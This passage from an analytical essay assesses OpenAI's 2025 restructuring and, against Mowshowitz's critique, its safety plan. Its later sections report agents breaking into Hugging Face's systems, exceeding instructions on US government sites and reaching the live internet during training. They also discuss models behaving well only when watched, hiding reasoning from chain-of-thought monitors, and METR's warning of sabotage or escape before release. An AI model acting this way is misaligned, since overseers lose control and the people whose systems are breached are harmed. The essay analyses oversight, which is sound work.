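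That stock gives the Foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors, as well as the power to remove them. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This is a small threat to the Foundation's control because, if votes followed the shares held at closing, the other shareholders would have needed about nine-tenths of their combined stock to reach two-thirds without the Foundation.

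A bigger weakness is that the two boards have almost the same members. At first Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, and OpenAI agreed to add a second within a year. The others are supposed to supervise themselves. The attorneys general required annual training to remind them when each duty applies, which seems a modest remedy. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control is "illusory" because the nonprofit has never imposed its values on the business (it did try once, in November 2023).

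The strongest conditions apply to safety and security, where the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Foundation committee chaired by Kolter can demand changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also gives this committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. OpenAI must notify the attorney general 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's mission or gives up its right to appoint directors.

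Not For Private Gain considers this a big improvement on the first plan but a significant downgrade from the old structure. It objects that the committee's exact powers are in a document that isn't public, and that the priority for the mission doesn't explicitly cover areas such as lobbying. OpenAI also agreed to keep the Charter, including its promise to stop competing and assist. But that promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it probably isn't legally binding.

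Mowshowitz's jibe was therefore accurate about the plan he saw, and is roughly half right about the result. OpenAI now has ordinary shares and no cap on profits, like a normal company, but few normal companies have directors who must ignore shareholders on even one subject. Altman can't take much credit for that difference. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Taylor acknowledges that OpenAI made several changes after talking to the attorneys general, and says the company is better for them.

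### The money and the charge of theft

Altman defends the move away from a pure charity by saying that AGI turned out to need far more capital than anyone expected, and that donors would not supply it. Early records support him. OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but Fortune (2024) reported that the charity had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. Musk had written, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." In 2018 Brockman told him that people were willing to donate but had a "very large appetite" for investing.

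This is a good argument for creating the for-profit arm in 2019 but a weaker one for the 2025 changes, because OpenAI had already attracted $13 billion from Microsoft with capped profits and a charity in full control. By 2025 investors were insisting on better terms, and OpenAI had signed funding deals that depended on granting those terms.

Taylor also argues that the restructuring created one of the best-funded charities in history. The Foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against AI's risks.

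Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI #12*, seven months before the deal, that the conversion "could plausibly become the greatest theft in human history". The charge depended on the charity getting too little for what it gave up. Reports at the time put the charity's compensation at about $30 billion, and the Foundation ended up with more than four times as much. OpenAI's rising value explains some of the increase, but the charity's share also rose, from between 9% and 19% under the reported offer to 26%.

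Whether 26% is fair depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Under the old rules, all profit beyond the investors' caps belonged to the charity. Now the Foundation's shares entitle it to 26% of that profit, or somewhat more if the warrant pays out. The new terms are better for the charity if OpenAI becomes a very successful software company, but could be much worse if it builds the superintelligence Altman describes in *Reflections*. Anyone who believes his forecast therefore has more reason to take Mowshowitz's charge seriously. Outsiders cannot do the full calculation because OpenAI has not published the details of the final caps or the warrant.

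Musk sued Altman and OpenAI, accusing them of betraying the charitable mission he had funded. He lost in May 2026 because of the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, so the verdict didn't settle whether they had betrayed that mission.

### Trust in Altman

Mowshowitz ends his reply by asking why anyone should trust OpenAI's structure in the situation Altman describes, and, if the answer is to trust Altman personally, how he has earned that trust. In *Reflections*, Altman points to better governance and doesn't ask for personal trust. But if a board can't realistically dismiss its chief executive, much still depends on his character.

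Altman's cofounders Sutskever and Brockman raised the same worry in a 2017 letter to him and Musk. They told Altman they hadn't been able to "fully trust" his judgment because they didn't understand what he was after. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and why he wanted so much to be chief executive. They also praised him for standing his ground against Musk over control of AGI when they had been ready to drop the question. They told Musk it was a bad idea to build a structure in which he "could become a dictator", even though he said he didn't want that, and Mowshowitz applies much the same rule to Altman.

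Mowshowitz's overall opinion of Altman is more favorable than these criticisms suggest. He thinks OpenAI has handled its releases more responsibly than many competitors, though less so than Anthropic, and he says DeepSeek, Meta, xAI and sometimes Google make it look good. This helps explain why he wrote in November 2025 that he wouldn't exchange Altman for an average replacement, while still believing the old board was right to fire him. The two views are compatible because a board can't supervise a chief executive who lies to it, even if he is better than his likely replacements.

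## Was OpenAI's safety plan equal to its claim that it could build AGI?

How much safety planning OpenAI needed depends on how seriously one takes Altman's claim that it knew how to build AGI.

### Hype or a plan?

Altman's qualifier "as we have traditionally understood it" narrows his claim. OpenAI usually defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and Time gives the example of managing a complex coding project. Altman was therefore claiming to know how to build a very capable worker, not to have built AGI already or to know how to build superintelligence, which he presents only as the next aim. Two weeks later, when rumors spread that OpenAI had built AGI, he told fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold, according to Fortune (2025).

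Critics attacked the claim at once. Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*, treated it as "a fresh pitch" from Altman, who had tried many others. Mowshowitz took it as a statement of intent: "Those who have ears, listen. This is what they plan on doing." He also made the claim sound more definite than it was by dropping the "may" from Altman's forecast about agents and adding that AGI would follow before long, with superintelligence shortly after.

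Later evidence supports Mowshowitz's reading. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that results in mid-2023 first convinced the company's researchers that they could scale up reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering. Pachocki has an interest in making OpenAI look farsighted, but if he is right, Altman's confidence rested on about eighteen months of private results. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946.

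### Did agents change what companies produce?

AI agents arrived in 2025, including OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which the company released in May. It is much more doubtful that agents "materially" changed the output of companies that year.

The clearest changes came later, inside AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August 2026. Several internal teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems because agents now handled much of that work. But when agents succeeded at a task lasting four to eight hours, a person had usually stepped in at least once. Researchers also gave agents very little high-level planning. So even in its own research, OpenAI fell short of the "highly autonomous" system in its definition of AGI.

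The economist Jason Furman wrote in "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (November 2026) that the signs of productivity gains from AI in the wider economy were "debatable and not large". Altman's forecast was therefore early, but right about the direction. The writer Benjamin Todd found a similar pattern when he scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in "AI wasn't overhyped" (October 2026). Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while almost everyone else had expected too little. An error of that size is a poor reason to dismiss Altman's plans as marketing.

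### Mowshowitz's argument

If Altman meant what he wrote, his safety plan had to be good enough for AGI and then for superintelligence. Mowshowitz argues that it wasn't, in four steps:

1. A company that sees a direct path to AGI should have far more to say about the risks than Altman did.
2. Iterative deployment has probably been good for safety so far, although it speeds up the race and makes people less likely to notice what is happening.
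3. Reacting to problems in present systems will not be enough to align superintelligent ones.
4. Even if it would be enough, OpenAI has given no reason to trust that it is serious about doing it.

Mowshowitz can accept almost all of OpenAI's case for gradual release and still reject the plan, because he only has to show that gradual release isn't enough.

### What OpenAI said about the risks

Mowshowitz quoted two sentences on safety from *Reflections* and wrote, "The silence is deafening." He found the interview little better, in which Altman said he expected serious, or potentially serious, short-term problems with cybersecurity and biology, and long-term risks that were hard to imagine precisely. The events of 2026 showed that Altman was right about cybersecurity.

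A short passage in a personal retrospective proves little about OpenAI's safety plan, since the company already had a separate policy, the Preparedness Framework, for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding what precautions they required. Altman's earlier writing is a better comparison. In "Planning for AGI and beyond" (2023), he wrote that OpenAI would operate as if the risks were existential. He defended gradual release in both essays, but in the earlier one he said that OpenAI would significantly change its approach if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for instance because releases were accelerating an unsafe race. In *Reflections* he announced a more ambitious goal and left out both the warning about existential risk and the condition for changing approach.

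Altman's colleagues were still worried. Pachocki writes that on the night of the 2023 results, he and a colleague stayed at the office "wondering how to alert people to the significance of this". In September 2026 he warned publicly that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common and called for international coordination. Mowshowitz was right that Altman's post left out something important, and Pachocki's essay suggests that people at OpenAI knew it.

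### The case for gradual release

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes the company's best recent case for iterative deployment. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI had not anticipated in its tests, so the company withdrew access and turned the failures into new tests.

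OpenAI also changed how it monitored the model. Earlier safeguards judged each action separately, so they could miss a series of acceptable steps that added up to something nobody would have approved. The new monitor reviews the whole sequence and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the following weeks.

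This is good evidence that testing alone isn't enough and that people learn from watching a system at work. But it comes from limited use inside the company. Altman argued for gradual release partly on the grounds that it gives society time to adapt, and society can't adapt to a model that only OpenAI's staff have used.

The costs Mowshowitz mentions are harder to measure. Pachocki says OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly develops its own successors, because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Yet he doesn't think greatly accelerating this research is the right choice for the field as a whole. People in a race reason this way, but that doesn't show how much product releases contribute to the race. Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing quickly is that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI against dangerous AI built by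 others, and that argument would hold even if OpenAI released nothing to the public.

Mowshowitz also worries that people will get used to each small step and miss the overall change. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that lawmakers and technical experts pressed the companies to slow down in 2026. They were reacting to agents that had broken into computer systems, so their alarm is weak evidence about whether a steady supply of better products keeps people attentive.

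### Faults that ordinary use won't reveal

Learning from use works well when a fault shows up early and does little damage. For example, OpenAI noticed that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained a model specifically to remember them. That model stayed aligned for longer.

A different kind of fault might appear only in a much more capable system. Suppose a model behaves well only because people are watching it, or because it can't yet get away with misbehaving. In everyday use it would look like a model that shares its makers' values, so users would have nothing to report. The difference would show once the model could act without effective supervision, when people might no longer be able to correct it. Mowshowitz doesn't give this argument in his reply to Altman, but it is a standard reason for thinking that the problems of superintelligence "will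 not work that way".

Pachocki now describes much the same difficulty. He calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment, because a model has to apply what it learned in training to situations that its training didn't cover. It must also keep to human values whether or not it believes that people are supervising it. He describes two main training methods, each with a weakness:

- Developers can reward a model for behaving well. This works in the average case but depends heavily on which situations the training covers.
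- Developers can build on the good behavior a model has picked up from its early training on text. But if they then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to bend its apparently good reasoning to suit the goal.

OpenAI's main way of checking the result is to monitor the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing their reasoning down.

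One serious reply to Mowshowitz is that working with present systems can produce methods that theorists might never have found. Researchers could hardly have developed chain-of-thought monitoring before reasoning models existed, and they developed training from human feedback, another important alignment method, alongside the early AI assistants. Pachocki also says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But he doesn't claim that such methods will keep up as models advance, and he thinks a satisfactory theory of generalization is unlikely to arrive soon without help from more powerful AI.

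Nobody can yet test whether Mowshowitz is right about superintelligence. Altman weakened his own case by telling Bloomberg that shipping products was the "only" appropriate answer, although *Reflections* also mentions alignment research. OpenAI's chief scientist now wants companies to scale their models only as fast as confidence in safety allows, which is a very different rule from releasing products and learning from them.

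### What went wrong in 2026

The plan ran into trouble well before superintelligence. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Pachocki notes that the agents respected a boundary against manipulating people but crossed others. Their training had only partly carried over to the new situation.

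In August OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, might also have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring, which required computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

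In late September OpenAI said it was reviewing several more cases, from the summer, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon reported that in one case, agents took information that the Securities and Exchange Commission had made freely available and posted it elsewhere online. The agents don't appear to have disclosed anything that wasn't already public.

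A training incident on 20 September was more awkward for OpenAI's safety plan. A model that was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web reached the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

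During the pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, since each new level of capability can bring behavior that nobody predicted. In November it set out its controls for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Models now train without an internet connection, and the system stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. In August, OpenAI had aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes and had then given staff another 30 to rule out a false alarm.

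OpenAI clearly learned from these incidents, but the most important lessons didn't come from released products. The September pause followed the behavior of an unreleased model in training, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. Altman's plan to learn from real-world use does little to address such dangers, because they arise before a product is released.

METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had warned about this gap in the same month that Altman published *Reflections*. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that AI agents could sabotage research or escape a company's control during training or internal use, and that tests just before release would catch none of this. METR's warning fits the events of 2026 more closely than Mowshowitz's argument does, since he was mainly concerned with systems far more capable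 than the present ones.

### Was OpenAI serious about safety?

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked on Codex, left OpenAI in 2025 and published "Reflections on OpenAI" that July. He thought OpenAI was doing more safety work than readers of Mowshowitz might expect, and that it should publish more of it. Most of the work he saw dealt with practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons, with less focus on an AI that seeks power or rapidly improves itself. His account fairly corrects any suggestion that OpenAI neglected safety altogether. It also supports Mowshowitz's narrower complaint, because the risks that received less focus are the ones that superintelligence raises, and many of the people who had worked on them had left.

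OpenAI's written commitments were mixed. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, one critic told his followers that it was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad to see the document updated. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework that applied to models it had released, and to internal ones only "in some cases". According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the Preparedness Framework still dated from 2023 as of August, and OpenAI was rewriting it.

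The pauses are better evidence of good faith. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had committed in the framework to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level, and in August OpenAI paused some of its training. Delaying the largest training run was expensive, and competitors kept working. Altman also spoke more plainly than he had in *Reflections*. He said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and, in remarks Mowshowitz quoted, that it was "a good time to slow down". Mowshowitz had written in January 2025 that he didn't see actions to back up Altman's words on safety. By autumn 2026 OpenAI had taken some, though most came after something had gone wrong.

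OpenAI now supports mandatory national safety requirements, and Pachocki wants outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce limits on scaling. But when OpenAI paused training in September, just after its safety case had failed, it kept the decision to resume for itself. It said it would resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards.
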